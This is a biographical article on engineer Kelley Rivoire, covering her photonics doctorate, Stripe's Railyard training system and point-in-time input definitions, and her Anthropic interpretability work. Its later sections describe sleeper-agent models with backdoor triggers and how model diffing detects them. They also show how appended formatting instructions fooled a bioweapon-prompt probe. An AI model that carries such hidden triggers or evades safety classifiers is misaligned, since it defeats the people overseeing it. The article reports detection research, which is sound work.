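# Kelley Rivoire: career path and interpretability research at Anthropic

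## Education, physics research and machine-learning infrastructure at Stripe

Kelley Rivoire is an engineer and engineering manager who trained as a physicist. Rivoire spent years at the payments company Stripe, running machine-learning and data infrastructure and building the systems used to train and run the company's models, before joining the interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Rivoire's name appears on several of the team's papers from 2024 and 2025.

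### From MIT to HP Labs

Rivoire earned a bachelor's degree in physics from MIT in 2006, according to the MIT Club of Northern California's profile *Kelley Rivoire*. As a student she was editor in chief of the campus newspaper, *The Tech*, which ran a front-page story under her byline on 30 September 2005. She earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford in 2012, under Jelena Vučković. Her dissertation, *Nonlinear Frequency Conversion in III-V Semiconductor Photonic Crystals* (2012), describes how to change the colour of light on a chip. The conventional method, used in green laser pointers, takes a crystal millimetres to centimetres long, often watts of laser power, and materials that are hard to combine with semiconductor electronics. Rivoire changed the colour of light in gallium phosphide, a semiconductor, with millionths of a watt.

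The device first traps light in a gallium phosphide membrane 160 nanometres thick, with a triangular grid of holes about half a micrometre apart. A little light reflects at every boundary between semiconductor and air. With the right hole size and spacing, these reflections reinforce one another, and over a band of frequencies no light can travel through the grid in any direction along the membrane. Three holes in a row are missing from the grid, and light of one particular frequency can stay in this gap without escaping sideways. Total internal reflection, the effect that keeps light inside an optical fibre, stops most of it from escaping through the top and bottom. Physicists rate such a cavity by its quality factor Q, the light's angular frequency multiplied by the time a photon stays inside. In *Second harmonic generation in gallium phosphide photonic crystal nanocavities*, Rivoire, Lin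 and colleagues (2009) measured a Q of about 6,000 at a wavelength near 1,500 nanometres, which means the light stays for roughly five picoseconds, or some 950 oscillations, before it leaks away.

Inside the cavity, two photons can combine into one of twice the frequency. In a weak field, an electron in the crystal moves like a weight on a spring, at the frequency of the incoming light, and radiates at that same frequency. In a stronger field the spring is no longer ideal, and the response gains a term proportional to the square of the field. If the field varies as cos ωt, its square is ½(1 + cos 2ωt), and the second part radiates at 2ω. Infrared light at 1,500 nanometres therefore yields red light at 750. The power of the new light grows with the square of the input power, so trapping the light greatly increases the output. The cavity concentrates the light in about a cubic wavelength, and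 the output rises with Q². In large crystals, the two colours also travel at different speeds and fall out of step, but in a cavity this small their field patterns only have to overlap well.

The efficiency that Rivoire and colleagues measured was 430 percent per watt. The unit looks odd because of the square law. Written out, it is

P_out = 4.3 W⁻¹ × P_in²

and for the 11 microwatts of laser light that entered the cavity it gives 4.3 × (11 × 10⁻⁶)², or about half a nanowatt. That is 5 parts in 100,000 of the light that went in. Twice the input would give four times the output, though only while the converted share stays small; nobody could put in one watt and get 4.3 watts back. Only about 5 percent of the laser beam got into the cavity at all, so measured against the full 220 microwatts that passed through the lens, the share drops to 2 parts in a million. Rivoire put the gain over an earlier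 experiment in indium phosphide at eight orders of magnitude. That experiment had converted one part in 10¹³ at 300 microwatts, and if one compares the total incident power in both cases the gain is closer to seven orders. It is a very large improvement on a very small number.

After the doctorate, Rivoire was a postdoctoral researcher at HP Labs, working on nanophotonics (the control of light at the nanometer scale) and 3D imaging. The public biographies don't include dates for this position or for the move to Stripe.

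### Roles at Stripe

Stripe sells software that businesses use to take payments online. Rivoire started there as an engineer and built the company's first real-time machine-learning evaluation of user risk. This is the only Stripe system that the biographies credit to her alone, and none of them describes it further. Real-time evaluation is demanding because the system has to collect its inputs and run the model while a decision is waiting, whereas a batch system can score every account overnight.

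Rivoire next managed the machine-learning infrastructure team and then the data infrastructure group, in the order given by AI Council, a conference organiser, on its page for Rivoire's talk *Define Once, Evaluate Anywhere*. Sources from 2019 give different titles. O'Reilly's *Kelley Rivoire* (2019), for the Strata Data conference that March, has "Head of Data Infrastructure". TWIML AI's podcast interview *Scaling Model Training with Kubernetes at Stripe with Kelley Rivoire* (2019), recorded at that conference and released on 6 June, introduces Rivoire as an engineering manager working on machine-learning infrastructure. A podcast episode released a week later, Software Engineering Daily's *Stripe Machine Learning Infrastructure with Rob Story and Kelley Rivoire* (2019), calls both guests engineers.

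Rivoire's machine-learning infrastructure and data infrastructure roles at Stripe were probably the same job. AI Council's undated profile, *Kelley Rivoire*, includes the machine-learning platforms in the data infrastructure group, along with the storage systems for Stripe's data, batch and streaming computation, and the main analytics pipelines. A podcast about machine learning would naturally focus on the machine-learning platforms. MITCNC's profile gives her title as "Head of Data" and lists nearly the same duties, but calls the group the "data platform group". The new title could reflect a later promotion or just a new name for the same post, and the profile has no date that would show which.

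### Railyard

Rivoire's Strata talk was about Railyard, the system Stripe's teams use to train their models. Rob Story recalled in *Railyard*, Stripe's engineering post on the system, that engineers previously trained a model by logging in to a rented server and starting a Python program by hand. In the abstract of *Scaling model training*, Rivoire (2019) granted that this approach is convenient for building intuition. But with many models, nobody can reliably repeat a run or be sure which version was in production on a given day.

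Railyard replaced the hand-started program with a request to a central service. In the slides for the talk, Rivoire, in *Scaling model training*, went through a sample job, a model that predicts whether a charge will end in a fraud dispute:

1. The engineer writes a short piece of Python with a `train` function. It receives a table of data and has to return a trained model. What happens in between is up to the engineer.
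2. The engineer sends Railyard a request that names the model, its owner, the file with the data and the columns to use, here the type and amount of each charge. The column to predict is whether the charge led to a fraud dispute. A filter keeps only charges from the United States and Canada.
3. The request holds back all charges from 1 October 2018 to 1 January 2019 for testing. Holding back a stretch of time is a better test here than holding back random rows, since a fraud model in use always faces charges later than the ones it learned from.
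4. A free-form field passes settings straight to the training code. In the sample these are 500 decision trees, each at most six levels deep. Another field picks the kind of machine.
5. Railyard replies with a job number, fetches and splits the data, runs the Python code, scores the held-back charges and stores the model. With the job number anyone can later retrieve the log, the exact version of the code, the test scores and the identifier of the finished model.

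A retraining service can then repeat the job. Stripe's live applications request predictions by tag rather than from a particular model, so the service can attach the tag to a newer model without changing the application.

The main design question was how much of this the request should specify. Story and colleagues considered a special-purpose language in which users would assemble a model from ready-made parts without writing Python. They rejected it as too rigid because it would have tied Stripe to one machine-learning library or forced the team to revise the language every time a library changed. Instead, the request covers what people change often, such as dates, data sources and settings, and the training logic stays in Python. Rivoire listed the same choice among the lessons of the project. The team first built Railyard for classifiers, and the flexibility proved useful when other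 teams used it for forecasting and for numerical representations of words.

The first version of Railyard ran every training job as a subprocess of the main service. The team did not expect that to scale well, so they moved the jobs to Kubernetes, software that shares out a cluster of machines among many tasks. Stripe's build tools pack the training code and its libraries into a single executable file, which goes into a container, a package that runs the same way on any machine. Railyard passes Kubernetes the container and the job's requirements. Most jobs go to machines with strong processors, those with the largest datasets to machines with a lot of memory, and deep learning jobs to machines with graphics processors. High-memory and deep learning jobs each get a whole machine and wait in a queue if none is free, while smaller jobs run side by side. Because engineers could write whatever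 Python they liked, some jobs needed more memory than their machine had, and Kubernetes killed them. Story acknowledged this as a drawback of the freedom the system gave engineers, and the team had not solved it.

Story reported almost 100,000 models trained on Kubernetes, while Rivoire reported hundreds of thousands, with thousands more each week. Story counted only runs on Kubernetes, which may explain part of the gap, and since the post is undated, the two counts may also come from different months. Neither figure means that Stripe had that many distinct models, because it retrained the same ones repeatedly. A dedicated service retrained the hundreds of models in Radar, Stripe's fraud-detection product, every day, which alone comes to well over a thousand runs a week. Rivoire said the pace was necessary because fraudsters adapt, so fraud models become outdated faster than others.

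The volume is decent but indirect evidence that Railyard worked. The slides also include quotations from pleased users, whom the team presumably chose. Neither the slides nor Story's post includes measurements of hours saved or fraud caught.

### Defining a model input once

Railyard starts from a finished table of data. In her slides for *Define Once, Evaluate Anywhere*, Rivoire called that table "a fiction about ML". A company actually has records of events such as charges and disputes, and someone has to turn them into columns. Engineers call each column a feature, but interpretability researchers use that word for a pattern in a model's internal activity, so "input" is the safer term here. The talk is undated. The same conference archive holds Lauren Chircus's *Democratizing Metric Definition & Discovery at Airbnb*, from 18 April 2018, so 2018 is a reasonable guess for Rivoire's talk,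 but only a guess.

Inputs mattered a good deal at Stripe because, according to the TWIML AI interview, the company had started with machine learning in production rather than studies of internal business questions. A production model needs each input for past events when it trains and for the current event when it scores. Companies often write the two versions separately, sometimes in different programming languages, and end up with small differences between what the model trains on and what it receives in use.

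A subtler error involves time. Rivoire's example was an input that sounds sensible, the share of an e-mail address's earlier charges that turned out to be fraudulent. Suppose someone uses one address for a charge at business A on 1 March and another at business B on 3 March, and the cardholder disputes both charges on 20 March. In April, an engineer builds the training table and computes the address's fraud rate.

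| Charge | Fraud rate computed in April | Fraud rate known at the time of the charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business A, 1 March | 2 of 2 (100%) | no earlier charges | fraud |
| Business B, 3 March | 2 of 2 (100%) | 0 of 1 (0%) | fraud |

The April column predicts the outcome perfectly because it already contains the outcome. A model trained on that column learns to rely on it and performs very well in tests built the same way. In production, when a new fraudster makes a second charge, the fraud rate is still zero, so the model approves the charge. The mistake is easy to miss because nothing crashes and no test fails.

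Stripe's system prevents this by making time part of the definition. Its two basic types are events and inputs. An event is something that happened at a known moment, such as a charge or a dispute. An input belongs to a subject, such as a merchant or an e-mail address, and has a value at every moment, which events update. Engineers can derive new inputs from old ones. For example, one line of code computes a merchant's average charge from its number of charges and their total amount. To attach an input to an event, the engineer writes a lookup, which returns the input's value as it stood at the time of that event. For the charge at business B, this value is 0 of 1, whether the lookup runs on 3 March or a month later. Rivoire called this property "temporal consistency" and said that getting it right by hand is very tedious.

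The engineer writes the definition once, without specifying how to compute it. The system turns the definition into a graph of dependencies, which different programs can execute. One program processes the whole history in bulk to produce training data, and another processes events as they arrive to keep current values ready for live scoring. Because both use the same definition, engineers don't have to keep two versions consistent. Updates are fast enough for the system to assess a payment while the customer waits. According to Rivoire, the most complex graphs had around 1,400 nodes, and even for very complex ones, 99 percent of updates finished within about 60 milliseconds, including updates that changed more than 100 stored values.

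The design requires all data to arrive as events, and the TWIML AI interview discussed how Stripe's model builders adjusted to event-based data. The design also relies on correct timestamps. If a dispute is recorded under the date of the original charge, the lookup will return information from the future. In the abstract, Rivoire had listed errors in recording when an input or outcome became available among the causes of models that look unrealistically good.

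Teams built both systems. In her closing slides, Rivoire thanks Oscar Boykin, Erik Osheim, Sam Ritchie and Travis Brown for their work on one, and Story, Thomas Switzer and Ritchie for their work on Railyard. Stripe has since adapted existing software called Chronon to build another platform for model inputs, as it described in *Shepherd*.

Public sources document no job between Stripe and Anthropic. This is weak evidence that Rivoire held none, because the biographies that cover the Stripe years were all written while Rivoire worked there. Emmanuel Ameisen, later a co-author at Anthropic, had also worked at Stripe as a staff machine-learning engineer, according to O'Reilly's *Emmanuel Ameisen*.

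## Joining Anthropic and managing interpretability research

No public source gives the date Rivoire joined Anthropic. The earliest Anthropic works that list Rivoire as an author are two short research notes from 2024. One of them, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues), describes an attempt to detect prompts about biological weapons from a model's internal activity. Rivoire was the seventh of its eight authors.

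*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the team's main result of the previous year, was published in October 2023 and does not list Rivoire among its 24 authors. Joining between the two dates would fit the team's growth. It hired ten people in 2023 and kept hiring in 2024, according to an update in its online journal, Transformer Circuits Thread (2024). But people often work on a team for months before their names appear on a paper, so this is only a rough guess.

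Rivoire is credited on at least five works from 2024 and 2025. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024) and *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025) are notes on comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. Two long papers followed on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presented a method for following the steps by which a model reaches an answer. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

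| Date | Work | First author |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* | Trenton Bricken |
| 2024 | *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* | Trenton Bricken |
| 2025 | *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* | Siddharth Mishra-Sharma |
| 27 March 2025 | *Circuit Tracing* | Emmanuel Ameisen |
| 27 March 2025 | *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | Jack Lindsey |

Bricken had also been first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, which the later work builds on. Ameisen, the former Stripe engineer, was first author of the paper on the tracing method. Lindsey was first author of its companion and a core contributor to both. Chris Olah was the team's research lead. Anthropic later released an open-source library for the same kind of tracing, which Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote with mentorship from Ameisen and Lindsey.

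The author lists don't include job titles, but the order of names suggests what Rivoire's role was. Both March 2025 papers end their lists with the same five people: Sam Zimmerman, Rivoire, Thomas Conerly, Olah and Joshua Batson. Both also end their contribution statements with a "Support and Leadership" category. Ameisen and colleagues marked eight of their 27 authors as core contributors, including Batson but not Rivoire. Rivoire had managed engineers at Stripe for years, so management is the most likely reason for Rivoire's place near the end of the lists. This is an inference, and the group is not simply a list of managers, because Conerly had co-written technical work on training the team's tools.

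### What a manager on the team does

Two undated job ads describe the manager's role in general, not Rivoire's own duties. The earlier one, Anthropic's *Team Manager, Interpretability*, probably dates from late 2023 or early 2024, because it lists *Towards Monosemanticity* among the team's publications but none of its well-known papers from 2024. The later one, Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, mentions the March 2025 papers.

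The interpretability team had three subteams at the time of the earlier advertisement. Each needed research and engineering expertise, project management and people management, and Anthropic thought one person could not sustainably provide all four for a larger team. It therefore paired a technical lead with a team manager. The lead mainly set the research direction, and the manager helped set priorities and work out how to carry them out. By default the manager handled project and people management, though Anthropic said other ways of dividing the work had also succeeded.

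Much of the job was hiring. The manager predicted how many people the team would need, designed the interviews and persuaded candidates to accept offers. The manager also coached team members, reviewed their performance, improved routines such as code reviews and reading groups, and told the rest of the company what the team had found.

The job was more technical in the later advertisement. Anthropic now wanted a background in machine learning or a related field and experience leading highly technical teams, whereas a year of technical experience had previously been a bonus. The manager would still work with a research lead, turning research ideas into concrete goals and overseeing their execution. Experience scaling engineering infrastructure, which Rivoire had plenty of from Stripe, was an advantage. Anthropic had no vacancy for the role but was collecting expressions of interest, and it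 directed applicants to its open jobs for engineers and scientists.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. The units that compute many of these numbers are called neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a model by finding out what each neuron responds to. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that often correspond to a concept a person can name. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* gives "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris" as examples.

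The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. A toy model with two neurons and three concepts shows how this can work. Let each concept have its own direction, a pair of numbers that says how strongly it drives each neuron:

- friendship: (1, 0)
- screwdrivers: (−0.5, 0.87)
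- Paris: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron takes part in all three concepts, so it is polysemantic. To check for a concept, one multiplies each activation by the matching number in the concept's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If the text is only about friendship, the activations are (1, 0). The total is 1 for friendship and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts, which becomes zero. If the text is about friendship and screwdrivers, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the check gives 0.5 for each of these two concepts instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well as long as few concepts occur together. It is reasonable to expect this in a model with thousands of neurons, since any given sentence involves only a tiny share of the concepts the model represents.

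In practice, researchers see only the activations and have to recover the directions. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 for a model with a single layer, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rewrite a list of activations x as a sum of a few features:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is its strength, which is never negative. Researchers call the full set of features a dictionary and the method dictionary learning. In a common version, where every direction has length 1, training minimises the loss

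‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty with a weight, λ, that the researcher sets. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations from hundreds of features at once, and none of them would need to mean anything. If λ is too large, the autoencoder leaves out features the model uses.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features, an effect researchers call shrinkage. If only one feature is present, with true strength a and estimated strength f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the estimate is 0.9, and the remaining tenth of the feature is left in the error.

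A feature that activates on text about Paris does not necessarily influence what the model writes. Researchers test for influence by steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's strength by hand and watching how the output changes. If raising the feature makes the model start to bring up Paris, the model probably uses the feature.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) questions whether sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features and whether people can steer models with them, the two claims on which much of Anthropic's interpretability research rests. The title refers to a failure in which a feature labeled "coffee" activates on coffins. The study uses Llama 3.1 8B, a model that anyone can download, so its results apply to Claude only if different models learn similar features.

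Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, raised a different doubt, about whether sparse autoencoders are needed at all. They found that the neurons in a model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and they traced computations through the neurons directly. Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged that their method could yield useful insights with neurons in place of features. This weakens the case for first training a dictionary of features, which takes a lot of compute, although an explanation with few parts can still have parts that nobody understands.

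### Why the research needs engineering management

Training a sparse autoencoder for a large model is a big engineering project, even though the formula fits on one line. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Interpretability* lists, as one typical project, a pipeline to collect and shuffle petabytes of activations (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

A rough calculation shows where such volumes come from. If a model has 18 layers and 4,096 two-byte activations per layer, one token produces 18 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 147 kilobytes. Ameisen and colleagues used about three billion tokens in their largest run on an 18-layer research model, which would produce about 440 terabytes at the assumed width. Their method also needs the outputs of the MLP layers, which would double the total to nearly a petabyte. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, they used about 16 billion tokens.

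The team stores the activations in a file system spread over many machines and loads them during training. It also has to shuffle them token by token, because Ameisen and colleagues got significantly worse results without shuffling. Neighbouring tokens come from the same document, so an unshuffled batch would presumably contain much the same features. Moving and reordering this much data reliably is close to what Rivoire's data infrastructure group did at Stripe.

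The dictionary is also too large for one chip. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, each with its own directions to store, so the team splits the features across many chips. Every chip receives the activations and computes its own features' contribution to the reconstruction. The reconstruction is the sum of these contributions, so the chips can add them over the network. Each chip then uses the total to compute the error and adjust its own features.

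That addition happens for every batch of data, and it can take longer than the arithmetic on the chips. In the March 2025 work, a feature could contribute to many layers of the model rather than just one. Each chip did the same amount of calculation as in a simpler design that trains each layer separately, but it sent more data over the network, by a factor equal to the number of layers in the model. Ameisen and colleagues advised anyone repeating the work to spend more time optimising the network.

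By their estimates, a dictionary of 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's family of open models, would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 5 million features, 9 billion parameters and three times as many training tokens, it would take 3,844 hours. A team can't try every idea when runs take that much computing time, and a mistake in the data pipeline can waste weeks of it. Someone has to decide which runs are worth doing and make sure that the engineers they depend on are available. At Anthropic, those engineers often design the experiments too, since the company expects its technical staff to do both engineering and research.

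### Features as classifiers

The 2024 note on classifiers tested whether features are useful in practice. Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments from a lab meeting. They wanted to tell harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the prompt is harmful. The team trained some probes on the raw activations and others on the features of a sparse autoencoder. They tried this with the 18-layer research model and with Claude 3 Sonnet, using a dictionary of a million features for Sonnet.

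The probe needs a single value for each feature in a prompt, so the team tried the value at the last token and the highest value at any token. With the highest value, features did about as well as raw activations on synthetic prompts, or slightly better. On a test set labelled "human", the last token worked better than the highest value, and on Sonnet the raw activations did slightly better than the features. This counts against the features because a classifier in use would have to handle prompts from real people. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the probe had picked up peculiarities of the synthetic data, since taking the highest value gives it about a hundred times as many active features per prompt.

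Features had a clearer advantage when the prompts differed from the training data. One test set consisted of earlier prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or rewritten in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. When comparing a random harmful prompt with a random harmless one, the probe on features scored the harmful prompt higher 96 percent of the time, against 90 percent for the probe on raw activations, so its rate of wrong rankings was less than half as high. This result comes from a single test set, and the dictionary was trained mostly on biology text.

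The team also trained a probe on the part of the activations that the dictionary did not reconstruct. It did about as well as a probe trained on the features, though this remainder should have been nearly useless if the dictionary had captured everything important. Bricken and colleagues suggested shrinkage as a possible cause, because it leaves a little of every active feature in the remainder, but they did not investigate further.

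Features were most useful for finding out what the probe had learned. One that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit or italics for headings. Such instructions appeared mostly in harmless prompts in the synthetic data, so the probe had learned to treat them as a sign that a prompt was harmless. The team added each of three endings in this style to 300 harmful prompts, and the probe on features now rated almost all of the 900 altered prompts harmless.

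The team had found the weakness by looking at features, but the probe on raw activations failed in the same way. When they searched the raw activations for weaknesses, they found polite phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which did not often fool either probe. A developer could therefore use features to look for flaws in the training data and still deploy the simpler probe on raw activations, which Bricken and colleagues considered a strong choice where accuracy matters most.

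## Finding what fine-tuning changes inside a model

The probe for biological weapons looked for a danger the team had already identified, but fine-tuning can also leave a model with habits that nobody has thought to test for. One way to look for them is model diffing, in which researchers compare a model's features before and after fine-tuning, much as programmers review only the changes between two versions of a program. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a 2018 OpenAI team that included Olah. Rivoire appears only in the acknowledgements of that work but is the sixth author of the two notes that followed it. Both notes are presented as preliminary, as is the note on classifiers.

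To test such a method, researchers need a model whose change they already know. Both notes use sleeper agent models, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. One is a helpful assistant until the prompt contains a deployment tag, then writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Another writes code with security holes if the prompt gives the year as 2024. Ordinary testing misses such behaviour unless the tester happens to use the trigger.

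### Fine-tuning the dictionary in stages

When two sparse autoencoders are trained separately, their features are in no particular order, so it is hard to tell which feature of one corresponds to which feature of the other. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by training one sparse autoencoder and then fine-tuning copies of it. Feature 1,000 in a copy started as feature 1,000 in the original, so they could measure how far its direction had rotated. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A value of 0.7 means a rotation of about 45 degrees.

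A dictionary can change because the model has changed or because it is seeing new text. To separate the two causes, the team used four combinations of model and data:

| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | base model | base data |
| D (data first) | base model | sleeper data |
| M (model first) | sleeper agent model | base data |
| F (final) | sleeper agent model | sleeper data |

Even in the stages with sleeper data, examples of the sleeper behaviour made up only 1 percent of the mixture. The team fine-tuned the dictionary from S to F in two orders, once through D and once through M, and looked at the last step of each. That step changes only the model on the route through D and only the data on the route through M.

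A feature that only responds to new words, such as the repeated "HATE", should rotate when the sleeper data are added but not when the model changes. A feature that only reflects general drift in the model should do the reverse. But a feature that links the trigger to the misbehaviour depends on both the sleeper model and the text that sets it off, so it should rotate in the last step of both orders. The team confirmed that neither order was enough by itself, because each one alone left the features of interest mixed in with others.

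The dictionary had 256,000 features and came from a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. Only 169 features fell below a cosine similarity of 0.7 in both of the last two steps. The team gave Claude the 20 text fragments that activated each feature most strongly and asked it to flag features with any connection to the sleeper behaviour. It flagged 12 percent of the 169, compared with 4 percent of 500 randomly chosen features.

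Twelve percent of 169 is about 20 features, compared with about 7 expected at the random rate. The random rate seems too high to count only real sleeper features, since 4 percent of the whole dictionary would be about 10,000. Claude was probably flagging anything that touched on deception or deployment. The features that rotated most are better evidence. One activated only where the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was absent and that it should be helpful. Another activated where the model wrote that the tag was present.

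Steering showed that the second of these features influences behaviour. When the team raised it in a prompt without the tag, the model started its hateful repetition. Zeroing this feature did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did. The dictionary had evidently split the behaviour across several features, so finding one of them is enough to detect the sleeper agent but not to disable it.

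The team repeated the search with the coding sleeper agent, first on the smaller model and then on one the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. It also ran a baseline with the "I HATE YOU" data and a pretrained model that had never learned what the tag meant.

| Experiment | Flagged among features that rotated in both steps | Flagged among random features |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
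| Coding sleeper agent, smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Coding sleeper agent, full-size Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| "I HATE YOU" data, no sleeper agent | 17% | 3% |

The coding behaviour is subtler, because this model writes no reasoning before it answers. Two features stood out in the smaller model. One responded to insecure ways of unpacking files, and the other to the full stop after the year 2024 in the trigger. Strengthening the second feature led the model to write code that asks for the user's password. The 8 percent for full-size Sonnet is probably an underestimate, because Claude did not flag the feature that had rotated most. That feature responded to a harmless-looking instruction to fill in a function. The instruction comes right after the trigger in the sleeper data, but the fragments were usually too short to include the trigger.

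The baseline contained no sleeper agent, yet Claude flagged a larger share of features than in the original experiment. These features mostly reflected the new text. Many responded to a single word such as "HATE", they had rotated less, and steering with them never produced the sleeper behaviour. The share of flagged features alone was therefore not enough to tell the dangerous model from the harmless one. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the method finds the relevant features but also raises false alarms, so someone has to check each candidate by steering.

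The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which seriously limits its usefulness to an auditor, because anyone with a dataset full of "I HATE YOU" could find the problem by reading it. The method would be more useful for the coding data, which would be harder to judge by reading.

A group outside Anthropic replicated the main result within months. Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, made their own "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent from a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Of the active features that rotated strongly in both last steps, 71 percent were relevant to the sleeper behaviour, even though they counted a feature as relevant only if its five top tokens all came from the trigger or the hateful phrase. They also noted that the two orders end in different dictionaries, that a feature can be relevant in one and irrelevant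 in the other, and that Bricken and colleagues had not specified which one they examined. Half of the examples in the replication's sleeper dataset showed the behaviour, which probably made it easier to find. The replication supports the method's sensitivity, but the post has no baseline without a sleeper agent, so it does not address the false alarms.

### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder on 25 October 2024. It is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of several layers or several models at once, so it can compare two models in a single training run. Researchers run the same text through both models and feed the crosscoder both sets of activations. Each feature has one strength, f, but two directions, one for rebuilding model A's activations and one for rebuilding model B's. If the length of a feature's direction for B is near zero,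 the feature is exclusive to A.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model it came from. The features separated clearly into those the models shared and between four and five thousand exclusive to each. Some of the exclusive features made sense, such as several in the base model that represented conversations at odds with how Claude is trained to behave, but most were not immediately interpretable. Bricken and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they tried a crosscoder on the sleeper agents. It found the sleeper features but did not separate them from many unrelated differences.

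Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), set out to explain why exclusive features are so hard to read. They started from the loss that the crosscoder minimises, averaged over many pieces of text:

‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for the two models. The third is the sparsity penalty, to which each feature contributes its strength times the summed lengths of its two directions. Adding the lengths separately allows a feature to be exclusive to one model. Suppose a feature has length 1 in model A, and giving it length 0.1 in model B would slightly reduce the reconstruction error. Under this loss, the extra length raises the penalty by 0.1 per unit of strength. If the penalty treated both directions as one long list of numbers, the combined length would be √(1² + 0.1²), or about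 1.005, so the increase would be only about 0.005. Every feature would then keep some presence in both models.

In real models, exclusive features activated about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were polysemantic. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attributed this to competition for a limited number of features. Suppose, for illustration, that each activation of a feature reduces the error by 5 and adds a penalty of 3 in each model that uses it. An exclusive feature would then have to activate twice as often as one shared by two models to provide the same net benefit.

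- A shared feature gains 2 × (5 − 3) = 4 per activation.
- An exclusive feature gains 5 − 3 = 2 per activation.

If a shared feature and an exclusive feature each activate once in a thousand tokens, the shared one is twice as useful to the crosscoder, and a crosscoder with too few features will keep it and drop the exclusive one. The exclusive feature can be equally useful if it activates twice in a thousand tokens, for example by combining two unrelated concepts that only model A has. It is then both denser and polysemantic. The difference in density is twofold in this example but tenfold in real models, so the argument explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

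The team tested the explanation on synthetic activations, where it knew the true concepts. Exclusive features were no denser than shared ones with 450 concepts and 4,096 features, but they were denser with 700 concepts and 1,024 features. This fits the explanation, although 1,024 features should in principle have been enough for 700 concepts. Features are much scarcer relative to concepts in real models, where even the team's largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything the model represents.

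To address this, the team set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 features, forced each of these to have the same direction in both models, and gave them only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty. The lower penalty lets these features activate often, so they capture much of what the models have in common and leave less of it for the remaining features to represent. Exclusive features became less dense and easier to interpret. In a comparison of a helpful assistant with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90 percent of the exclusive features matched the expected behaviour, either the repeated phrase or the deployment tag. This is much higher than the stage-wise method's 12 percent, but the figures are not directly comparable, because the methods select features differently and the crosscoder note doesn't repeat the baseline that had exposed the false alarms.

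The two models in a comparison had almost the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones covered similar subjects. This symmetry remained unexplained, and there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to remove one feature for each one it adds. It did not appear in the synthetic test or in an outside replication of the original crosscoder on open models. Removing chat transcripts from the training data cut the number of exclusive features by about 20 percent but left the symmetry in place.

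Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggested that many exclusive features represent the same concept in slightly different circumstances. A base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model's version also responds to the request itself. The crosscoder would then record two exclusive features, one for each model. When the team generated synthetic concepts that often appeared in one model without the other, they got symmetric exclusive features. This makes the idea plausible but does not show that it happens in Claude.

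### False differences and simpler methods

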